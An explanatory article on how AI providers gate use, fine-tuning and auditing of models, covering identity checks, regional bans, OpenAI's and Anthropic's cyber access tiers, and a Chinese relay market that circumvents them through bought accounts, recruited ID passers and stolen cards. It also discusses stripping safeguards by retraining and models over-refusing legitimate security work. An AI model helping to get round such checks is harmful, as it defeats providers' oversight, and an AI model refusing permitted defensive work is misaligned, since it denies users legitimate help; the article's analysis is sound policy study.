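# Access controls on the fine-tuning, use and auditing of AI models, and how they are circumvented

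## What providers control, and how they decide who gets access

Access controls on AI models are the rules and checks by which a company decides who may use a model, train it further or inspect it. They matter most for the large language models behind chatbots and coding tools, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Both companies keep their strongest models on servers, which customers reach through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. People disagree about how the companies should use this control. Some want them to unlock stronger capabilities for customers who prove who they are, while others expect restrictions to encourage a grey market. Auditors ask for deeper access than customers get, and some people would leave the whole decision to governments.

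### Why a provider can gate one model and not another

A trained model is stored as a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes this file, so anyone can download, run and retrain the model. The provider of a closed-weight model keeps the file. Developers cannot enforce checks on who uses an open-weight model, because people can run their own copies without logging in anywhere. Developers also cannot see what these users ask, or take the copies back if the model turns out to be dangerous. Users can even remove the safeguards inside the model by retraining it.

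A provider can withdraw a model after release if it has kept the weights private, but it cannot recall weights it has published. In June 2026 Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline within days of unveiling them, to comply with a directive from President Trump against their use by foreign nationals, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

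The name for this arrangement comes from *Structured Access*, a paper written at Oxford. Shevlane (2022) argued that a model is both information and a tool, and that a developer can let people use the tool while keeping the information. Publishing only part of the information does not work. Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive output, released the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users either could not get it to work or found substitute code online and had the full chatbot. Shevlane therefore wanted controls on how people use a model, along with controls that stop them from altering or rebuilding it to remove those limits. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which was open only to approved users, though he acknowledged that OpenAI's motives were partly commercial.

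Access can mean using a model, fine-tuning it or auditing it, and a provider can be generous with one and strict with another. Using a model means sending it a request and getting an answer. This leaves the parameters unchanged, and the provider can look at each exchange as it happens. Fine-tuning is further training on a customer's own examples. It changes the parameters, so it can also change behaviour that the provider deliberately trained in. The provider has to judge a whole set of examples, or the altered model, instead of one question at a time. Shevlane, writing when OpenAI was still only planning to offer fine-tuning of GPT-3, proposed that developers vet each modification on safety and ethical grounds.

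Auditing means testing a model or checking its developer's claims about its safety. It may require access that ordinary customers don't get, such as a view of the model's internal workings. People disagree about how much an auditor should see. Shevlane suggested an arrangement in which the model stays with the developer. The researcher uploads an analysis tool, and the developer runs it on the model and sends back the results.

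### From sign-up to answer

A developer at a small software firm who wants to build Claude into the firm's product faces a series of checks between opening an account and reading the first answer. Some of these checks apply only if something about her account draws attention.

**Account, phone and payment.** *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) lists the basic requirements as a phone number, a credit card and a matching billing address, and says that users in mainland China need a foreign card. Meeting these requirements shows that somebody controls a phone line and can pay, but not that the phone subscriber, the cardholder and the user are the same person, or what the user wants the model for.

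Anthropic allows access only from countries on its supported list, according to the policy wording in 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026). China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus are among the countries not on it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* apply the restriction to businesses, and Anthropic applies it to individuals too. The restriction is hard to enforce because the network address a provider sees may belong to a relay, a third party that passes on other people's requests through accounts it controls.

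**Company ownership.** Before September 2025, a company from an unsupported region could use Claude through a subsidiary incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) ended this. It barred any organisation whose ownership structure puts it under control from an unsupported region, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. If our developer's firm is in Singapore and belongs to a Singaporean holding company owned by a Chinese group, the firm is barred. A 40% Chinese stake falls below the 50% threshold, though the broader wording about control might still cover it.

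Anthropic said it imposed the ban because governments in these regions can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and because the companies could use Claude to advance their own models, including by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, citing the *Financial Times*, named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as firms that the ban could affect.

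Anthropic's revised regional policy took effect on 12 November 2026. It covers entities that are incorporated, headquartered, majority-owned or controlled in unsupported regions, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* (2026). 72news.ru reported that it also counts majority ownership by private citizens of those countries, applies to a barred company's staff wherever they are, and extends to cloud platforms and resellers. *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России*, in the Russian business daily Kommersant, reported that Anthropic presents the revision as a clarification of existing rules and connects it with preparations for a stock-market listing.

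An ownership test relies on company records, which show who holds the shares on paper. Anthropic did not explain in its 2025 announcement how it would determine who really owns or controls a customer. The test also cannot detect whether a wholly American firm is passing its access on to others.

**Identity document.** In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie, a form of the know-your-customer check used by banks. According to Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude*, users may be asked when they try to access certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. The ID must be the physical original. An outside firm, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can open the records, for instance to review an appeal, but does not copy the images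 to its own systems.

It is unclear how many users face this check. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* noted that Anthropic had not disclosed the share. A company spokesperson said in June that the check was for a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, to give them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). That description is narrower than the one on the help page.

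A passport with a matching selfie is good evidence of a person's name, age and nationality, and that the holder was at the camera on one occasion. It does not show where the holder lives, and Anthropic's rule for individuals depends on where they are. Anthropic may still ban someone after verification on several listed grounds, including having created the account from an unsupported location. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* describes a Russian citizen who said that he lived in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa, and that he lost his account right after showing his passport. The reason is unknown. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), some holders of Chinese passports reported closed accounts and others reported continued use. This evidence does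 not show whether Anthropic treats nationality as a proxy for location or was acting on other signals.

OpenAI started with organisations a year earlier, in April 2025, when it introduced a "Verified Organization" status that unlocked advanced models and extra capabilities on its developer platform, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported. The current rules, in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, describe two checks, and a customer may have to pass one or both. For business verification, the firm supplies its legal name, address and official documents and, if asked, a tax or registration number. OpenAI may compare these with public registers and run a risk screening. For identity verification, an individual presents a physical document and, on request, a selfie. Each individual can verify only one account or organisation. Without that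 limit, one willing person could verify any number of customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in the consequences of failing a check. A customer whom OpenAI does not approve keeps the access she already had, whereas Anthropic may check an account that is already under suspicion. The difference is only partial, since *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* explains that OpenAI also sometimes asks individual users to prove their identity before it treats them as eligible.

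**Approved purpose.** OpenAI's business check can include questions about what the firm does and how it intends to use the models. Some features need a separate review, and trusted access programmes, which give vetted users capabilities that providers block for everyone else, build on this step. In the GPT-3 era, OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, those it disallowed, such as spam, and those it would judge case by case. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) relies mostly on general rules, with some prohibitions for everyone and extra requirements for high-risk uses. If our developer's product helps to decide who gets a loan, for example, a qualified human has to oversee the decisions and the people affected have to know that AI is involved. The provider can tell whether she keeps to her declared purpose only by comparing it with the requests that follow.

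**Credentials.** She now receives an API key, a secret string of characters that her software attaches to every request. A valid key ties a request to an account but not to a person. Once her product is on sale, the people typing into it will be her customers, most of whom Anthropic has never checked. Anthropic addresses this in writing, by applying its usage policy to everyone who submits an input, including end users of other companies' products. OpenAI chose to screen third-party services that offer direct access to its models, starting on 20 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

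**Content classifiers** are the first control that examines what a user is asking. A classifier is a program, often a smaller model, that sorts text into categories such as harmless or dangerous. Anthropic reserves the right to block or limit outputs in real time. Such a filter works from the text alone, and a request to find a flaw in code reads much the same whether the sender means to fix the flaw or exploit it.

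**Data retention.** Some misuse shows up only across many requests, so to find it, a provider has to keep records, or at least summaries, for a while. Qian describes an Anthropic system, Clio, that looks for patterns across conversations and accounts. It found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, which Anthropic then banned. Anthropic also uses what it learns this way to revise its rules. After seeing state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites, it gathered its scattered prohibitions on such campaigns into one section, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). However, the records only show what accounts did, and a provider that tries to infer which accounts belong to the same person can link unrelated accounts or miss related ones. Retention also creates a risk for honest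 users, whose prompts may contain trade secrets or private matters.

**Suspension.** If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user, slow or limit her use, suspend her, or close her account, and she can appeal. Suspending or closing an account keeps the person out only if she can't easily get another one.

### What the controls are meant to achieve

Defenders of access controls claim four benefits for them, and each leans on different checks.

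The broadest aim of access controls, and Shevlane's central one, is to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them while letting everyone else use the safe ones. This requires the provider to tell the two groups apart, or at least the two kinds of request, and it only works if no comparable model is available without such controls. Shevlane pointed out that if others can easily reproduce a system, they can share it without the controls.

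Controls are also meant to make misuse traceable. A provider that knows who its customers are can link a harmful request to a person, which may deter misuse. *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, disputes this reasoning, which it says depends on several conditions. These include that some class of transactions carries heightened risk, that milder remedies are inadequate, that the provider can detect exactly when a customer engages in such a transaction, and that detection leads to enforcement. American banks must report every currency transaction above $10,000, a threshold that a clerk can apply without judgement. Nobody has drawn such a line between risky and routine cybersecurity work, and the essay predicts that firms would avoid the field rather than accept the scrutiny. It does accept that identity checks may make sense for early access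 to the most advanced systems in critical areas.

That exception resembles the claim that controls give defenders a head start. When a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, the provider can let the people who maintain important systems use it first, so they can repair the flaws before attackers have the same help. When the Trump administration lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June 2026, Anthropic released the model to what it called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", as O'Brien reported. The advantage is meant to be temporary, and its value depends on how quickly defenders can repair the flaws they find and how long it takes attackers to get an equally good model.

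Lastly, controls are meant to prevent copying. Distillation needs a large number of answers from the original model, so a provider can make it slower and more expensive by limiting how many requests each customer may send, which Shevlane had already recommended, and by refusing access to likely copiers. A limit per customer does little if one copier can pose as many customers. Preventing copying also partly benefits the provider itself. In 2025, Anthropic said it was worried that companies under Chinese control would use its models to build their own and then "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries, of which Anthropic is one.

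## The case for unlocking stronger capabilities by verified identity

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that a content filter cannot stop hackers from using AI models without also stopping defenders, because their requests can look the same. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) therefore proposes considering who is asking.

Suppose that 1,000 people ask a model to find flaws in some code, and that 990 are defenders and 10 are attackers. A filter that checks only the text has to treat them all alike, so the provider can either refuse 990 defenders to stop 10 attackers or help everyone. If the provider also checks identities, and 900 of the defenders and one of the attackers pass, it can answer those 901 people and refuse the rest. These numbers are invented, but the argument depends on the check turning away a much larger share of attackers than of defenders.

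Refusing everyone may also hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker can try another model, and OpenAI expected in February that many capable models, some open-weight, would soon be widely available. A hospital's security team can often use only the tools its employer has approved. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. When the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June, nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter of protest, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

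Anthropic also argued that defenders should get a head start right away. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread before long, possibly to developers with no commitment to using them safely. In tests that Anthropic shared with Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the model turned newly disclosed flaws into working attacks in hours instead of weeks.

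Verifying a person's identity does not establish what they intend to do. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) answers that risk depends on the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy and the level of access, as well as on the model. Both companies therefore ask applicants what work they do, and require more proof before unlocking stronger capabilities.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

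OpenAI launched this programme on 5 February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it called its most capable in cybersecurity. It had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as help stealing credentials, and had added classifiers to detect suspicious activity. OpenAI acknowledged that these measures could interrupt legitimate work, and trusted access was meant to reduce the interruptions.

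In April, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported that individuals went through an automated identity check and companies could request access for a whole team. Researchers who needed a still more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. Trusted users still had to follow OpenAI's general usage policies, and the company said it would prevent them from stealing data, making or deploying malware, and testing systems destructively or without permission.

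On 14 April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It added tiers for customers willing to prove they worked in cyber defence, and it offered the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less security work and to do more of it, such as analysing compiled software without the source code. Defenders do this to find out whether a program is malicious.

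GPT-5.4-Cyber went first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI warned that it might restrict the model's use under zero data retention, where the provider keeps no record of prompts and answers, and through other companies' platforms, where OpenAI knows less about the user and the purpose of a request. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named some of the organisations in the programme, many of them large banks and security companies, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI also gave the model to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, to test its capabilities and safeguards.

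In August OpenAI split access into two tiers within Daybreak, its suite of cybersecurity products. OpenAI describes Trusted Access for Cyber as the "governance model" for Daybreak. Most defenders start with Daybreak Blue, which covers work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking that fixes work. Daybreak Red, for customers who do authorised vulnerability research and security testing, adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity.

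A request to a standard model can fail because a separate classifier blocks it or because OpenAI trained the model itself to refuse. The Blue tier removes the classifier blocks, and the specialised models behind the Red tier also refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests that professional attackers, or people imitating them, might make. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had completed 57.3%, and researchers had complained about persistent refusals.

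Passing the checks for Blue therefore made almost no difference for this kind of work. This is partly because most of the requests OpenAI chose fall outside the everyday defensive work that Blue is for. The test does not measure how well Blue serves someone investigating a break-in.

OpenAI also tightened its login requirements. Accounts with fewer safeguards are more attractive to thieves, and an identity check at sign-up doesn't stop someone from stealing the account later. From 1 September, individuals in Daybreak had to log in with hardware security keys, which are small physical devices. In November, OpenAI introduced a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, and required API requests to come from approved networks by default, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

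#### What OpenAI held back from GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September, was a harder case. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. The rating means that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

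OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. In the company's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used what it knew about customers to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considered higher-risk.

At launch, Astra could help with defensive tasks such as secure code review, but OpenAI blocked functions such as creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. OpenAI admitted that its safeguards would create more friction than it ultimately intended and could block legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

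OpenAI said on 1 September that access through Daybreak Blue would follow, but by the end of November it had only partly kept this promise. According to OpenAI, a customer with Blue alone still gets Astra with standard safeguards. Blue users get fewer refusals only if they work in an organisation that OpenAI has also approved for Red, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red itself. GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval. In August OpenAI had described both tiers as available to approved individuals. Individuals can now apply only for Blue, though a few may have Red as an exception. As the models became more capable, a verified identity alone unlocked a smaller share of what they could do.

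### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic started with a small group of organisations it selected. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were all to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and Anthropic would provide up to $100 million in usage credits.

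In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and telecoms companies and healthcare providers. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

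This criterion favours organisations that many others depend on over individually trustworthy people, so a careful researcher who works alone would not meet it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that the company kept the group small because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release.

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a Cyber Verification Program that reduced the safeguards on its less capable Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. On 6 October it merged the two into one programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest tier. The table sets out the programme's rules as of early December 2026, taken from Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*.

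| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Typical users | Security teams, open-source maintainers, independent researchers | Security testing firms, in-house teams that simulate attacks | Teams with authority to test critical systems |
| Permitted work | Malware analysis, responding to incidents, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, simulated attacks, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
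| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

A penetration test is an attempt to break into a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. To qualify for Specialized Access, a company that runs a power station must also show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application for this tier with the US government.

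Individuals applying for Defense Access must pass Anthropic's photo-ID check and describe their security work. An organisation must also provide its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs evidence of professional standing in its own name, such as an accreditation or recent public credit for reporting a vulnerability. Smaller firms without such evidence can qualify if they have been in business for a year, publish information about their services, employ at least two certified testers and supply a redacted client document.

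Every tier bans the mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that make a service unavailable, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported that under Red Team Access, the classifiers still act in real time against the most dangerous work, such as deploying ransomware. Anthropic warns that the classifiers may block some permitted work by mistake.

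The programme leaves Anthropic's safeguards for research biology unchanged in every tier. Even a biologist who passes all the checks for Red Team Access faces the same biology filters as before, because being trusted with malware does not qualify someone to work with pathogens.

Members normally have to let Anthropic keep records of their use. Organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without this record-keeping. Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let eligible organisations store the records in cloud systems they control. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, which cannot yet support human review of automated safety flags, Anthropic offers the programme only to organisations with an exemption.

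Defense Access currently requires multi-factor authentication and API keys that expire within seven days. The expiry date limits how long someone who finds a leaked key can use it to get the same reduced safeguards.

From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant authentication, a login that a fake website cannot trick users into giving away. Members must also stop using API keys. Anthropic recommends that software instead prove its identity through the organisation's own infrastructure and receive short-lived credentials. The deadline still stood in early December. The two higher tiers already require phishing-resistant authentication, along with background checks and organisation-controlled devices. The help page is inconsistent about whether members of these tiers can use API keys. Its requirements include replacing keys at least every seven days, but its instructions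 for Anthropic's developer console tell members to turn API keys off.

Membership covers work on an organisation's own systems and independent research for bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. A firm needs separate approval for each service it offers to customers. In an approved managed service, the firm's staff operate the model, and the customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Without such a rule, one approved company could give access to any number of unverified people. OpenAI likewise forbids Daybreak customers to resell their access or build it into products for others.

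### One request, three senders

Three people with a company's permission might each ask Claude Opus 5.5 to test whether an intruder could get into the company's network and reach its customer records.

The first has an ordinary account. Anthropic has only her word that she has permission, and an attacker could say the same. Anthropic's classifiers would probably block the request at once. She can still ask Claude to review her own code, repair known flaws or sort through security alerts.

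The second is an independent researcher with Defense Access. Claude can help him analyse a flaw and confirm that it is real. But a simulated attack on the network counts as Red Team work, and individuals cannot apply for that tier, however good their record is, so he should expect to be blocked at some point.

The third works for a testing firm with Red Team Access. Her firm also needs approval for client work because the network belongs to a customer, and she must be on the team named in the firm's application. If these conditions are met, Claude can carry out the test with her. The customer receives a report and never uses the model.

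Anthropic tested how the same model behaves at these levels of access. It made five attempts at each of ten challenges from CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations. Without programme access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) noted that this success rate is effectively the same as the 67.6% achieved without any safeguards, which represents Specialized Access.

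These results support the claim that a provider can give different people different amounts of help with the same task. However, the classifiers did not limit an approved testing firm on these challenges. If a member turned out to be dishonest, Anthropic would have to rely on its vetting, its monitoring and the bans that these challenges did not trigger. Because the challenges were offensive, the 46 blocks under Defense Access are mostly what Anthropic intended, and they do not measure how often that tier obstructs ordinary defensive work.

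### Privacy, exclusion and the power to choose

Under trusted access, defenders give up privacy by identifying themselves and letting the provider keep records of their work. The records may be more sensitive than the identity documents, because a security researcher's prompts can describe flaws that nobody has repaired yet. A thief who obtained those prompts could use them to break into other people's systems.

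Anthropic replies that it needs the records to detect misuse, and offers the exemptions and planned customer-controlled storage described above. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing CyberScoop, reports that OpenAI handles retention separately from Daybreak approval and lets customers opt out of training on their Daybreak usage. Anthropic's arrangements are for organisations, so an independent researcher who joins its programme has to accept retention, and still gets only the lowest tier.

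Small defenders face other barriers. A large company may already have managed devices, background checks and certified staff, while a two-person firm has to acquire them before it can apply for Red Team Access. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reported that some researchers think the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Providers make the same argument against blanket refusals, and it applies equally to a tier that refuses nearly all advanced work.

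The companies respond partly with money. OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits to security teams in February, and in November it backed a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with few resources. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

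Anthropic also argues that many defenders do not need direct access to a model. It sees the most risk in users who can steer a model with their own prompts, and much less in users who can only receive a suggested repair or a security alert. It is therefore working with security companies to run Mythos inside their products. This could help a small hospital that wants its systems repaired, but it does much less for an independent researcher, whose work consists of asking questions that a product's designers did not foresee.

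Foreign defenders may be turned down for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* states that the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or that a government could compel access. It is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic responds to the charge of exclusion by saying that it has already expanded abroad and is working with the US government to admit more organisations. Axios reported that by June, Australia, Canada, the European Union, New Zealand and South Korea had said they had access to Mythos. Those are US allies, however, and their access does little for a hospital in a country that Anthropic does not support.

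The companies that sell the models make all of these decisions. Axios said selective access was creating a new centre of power in cybersecurity, and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. It also pointed out that this lets the companies charge for powerful models while keeping them from the public. In the same issue, Axios cited a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers in the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, to help it use Mythos for offensive operations.

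OpenAI is trying to make access decisions less personal. It wrote in April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wanted clear criteria, strong identity checks and more automation. A commercial contract does not guarantee access to Daybreak. However, OpenAI also considers how far an applicant could strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This requires judgement and probably favours well-known organisations. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

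In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public institutions might be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects such as Glasswing. Six months later, it involved the US government in its reviews for Specialized Access and described no outside reviewer for the other two tiers.

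## The case that restrictions create a grey market

Some people excluded by identity checks buy access from somebody else. In May 2026 Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described this trade in mainland China in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Anthropic does not offer Claude there, but relays sell it openly for a fraction of the official price. Qian thinks Anthropic's checks keep these relays in business.

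Qian argues that when Anthropic adds a new check, a Chinese developer who wants Claude still wants it but finds it harder to sign up alone, so he becomes willing to pay someone who can pass the check for him. A supplier who has learned to pass it can do so for many customers. Qian says this has happened with every restriction that American AI companies have added, from regional blocks to photo-ID checks. She compares it with China's internet censorship, which turned virtual private networks (services that hide where a user is) into a thriving industry.

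People can pay to get past even a live selfie check. Qian reports, partly from informal conversations, that agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks in person. Something similar happened earlier with Worldcoin, a project that scans users' eyes to prove they are human. Traders sold iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30 each. The people recruited may suffer later, since a buyer could reuse their images to open bank accounts in their names.

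The restriction also leaves Anthropic knowing less about its users. If the developer had his own account, Anthropic could follow what he asked over several months. When he uses a relay, his requests arrive mixed with other customers', and if Anthropic closes one account, the relay can send his next request through another. Qian points out that a terrorist who wanted help with a biological weapon could hide in the same way. She gives no example of this happening, but Anthropic would struggle to identify such a person from the relay's traffic.

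### Who takes part, and why closing one relay changes little

Anthropic and the White House have described these networks mainly as a way for Chinese AI companies to copy American models. Qian thinks this mischaracterizes a much larger market. Its buyers include students, professors, hobbyists and software developers, along with companies that use Claude internally or build it into their own products.

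Several kinds of business operate between these buyers and Anthropic. Most never deal with each other directly, and hardly anyone runs the whole supply chain. Suppliers obtain accounts in bulk, along with the phone numbers, payment methods and verified identities they need. Relays run on those accounts and accept payment in Chinese currency. Some of the relays' customers are resellers, who buy access wholesale and sell it to individuals.

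If Anthropic closes all of a relay's accounts, the suppliers still have accounts to sell and the customers still want Claude. A competitor can serve those customers, or the same operator can return under another name. Qian says a replacement can appear within hours. To shrink the market for longer, Anthropic would have to make accounts scarce or give the customers a better alternative.

Evidence from outside Anthropic's market supports this. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 relays that academic researchers had used to reach models from various companies. Eleven ran on freely available software, so their operators did not have to build a relay from scratch. One drew on more than 54 upstream suppliers and could presumably keep running if it lost several. Anonymous individuals operated 15 of the 17. Four had closed by the time the researchers finished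 the paper, though nobody traced where their customers went.

Chinese law may help keep relays small. AI services in China must register and pass a security assessment, which most relays skip. Qian says small operators usually escape punishment and that the risk grows with the size of the business. Operators therefore have a reason to stay too small to attract attention, and many small sellers are harder for a provider to police than a few big ones.

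Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of this market. Markovic's (2026) *80,000 relay servers help users in China* gives that number in its headline but "over 10,800" in its summary. Neither number shows how many people use the servers, since one server may handle a single user or thousands. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other models. Qian notes that Singapore, which has fewer people than New York City, had the highest use of Claude per head in the world in April 2026. Some of that use may come from China, but Singapore also has many technology companies.

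### How a relay can charge 15 cents for a dollar of tokens

Providers bill by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Qian found that relays usually charge 1 yuan for tokens that cost $1 from Anthropic. The official exchange rate on 4 December 2026 was 6.7050 yuan to the dollar, according to TASS's *Yuan strengthens against dollar to four-and-a-half-year high*. Tokens that cost $100 from Anthropic would therefore cost 100 yuan, or $14.91, through a relay, a saving of 85%.

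Some offers are even cheaper. Qian mentions prices as low as 10% of Anthropic's, which at the December rate would be about 0.67 yuan per dollar of tokens. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* repeats a forum user's claim of a 93% discount, without confirming it.

Chinese developers call the way relays make money at these prices "one fish, three meals". A relay earns a markup on access, saves money by delivering less than the customer paid for, and may sell the records of what customers asked.

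Relays make a profit by getting access for even less than their customers pay. A subscription makes this possible because its price is fixed, while the official API charges for every token. A relay that buys a $200 subscription and resells it at 1 yuan per dollar of tokens recovers its money once customers use about $1,340 of tokens at official prices. Everything after that is profit, until the subscription reaches its limit or Anthropic closes the account. Relays also resell promotional credit and discounts meant for other customers. Some accounts come from stolen payment cards, though Qian could not establish how many. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026) reports that a second investigation, by Matt Lenhard, also found fraud among the sources of cheap access.

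**Delivering less** can mean model substitution, where the relay answers a request with a different model from the one the customer paid for. It might send a request for Opus, Anthropic's more expensive model, to a cheaper Claude model or a Chinese open-weight model and label the answer "Opus". The customer may not notice on easy questions. The relay can also bill for more tokens than the request needed. At 1 yuan per dollar, a relay cancels the whole discount if it counts 6.7 times as many tokens as Anthropic would.

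**The sale of logs** remains unverified. A relay can read every question and answer that passes through it, and a programmer's sessions with Claude could be valuable for training another model. Several Chinese developers told Qian that the logs were the real source of profit and that cheap access only served to attract customers. She also found collections of Claude's answers online with no clear origin. She acknowledges that nobody has verified whether relays systematically collect and sell logs, or to whom, though elsewhere in the article she writes, less carefully, that users' data "demonstrably enters downstream markets".

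Others dropped the doubt. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* states as fact that reselling customers' prompts is one of the ways relays keep prices low. IBTimes UK kept Qian's caveat. To confirm the claim, an investigator would have to trace conversations from a relay to a buyer. Testing the relay's answers would not be enough, since a relay can store a conversation and still return a perfect answer.

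These low prices count against the claim that restrictions create the market. Buyers who only wanted a way past Anthropic's regional block should be willing to pay more than the official price, but they pay much less. The subscriptions, discounts and stolen cards that make this possible would still exist if Anthropic opened in China. Qian herself says that Chinese users now care about cost as well as access. The relays that Zhang and colleagues tested also sold models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that sells directly to customers in China, and one relay charged five times DeepSeek's own price.

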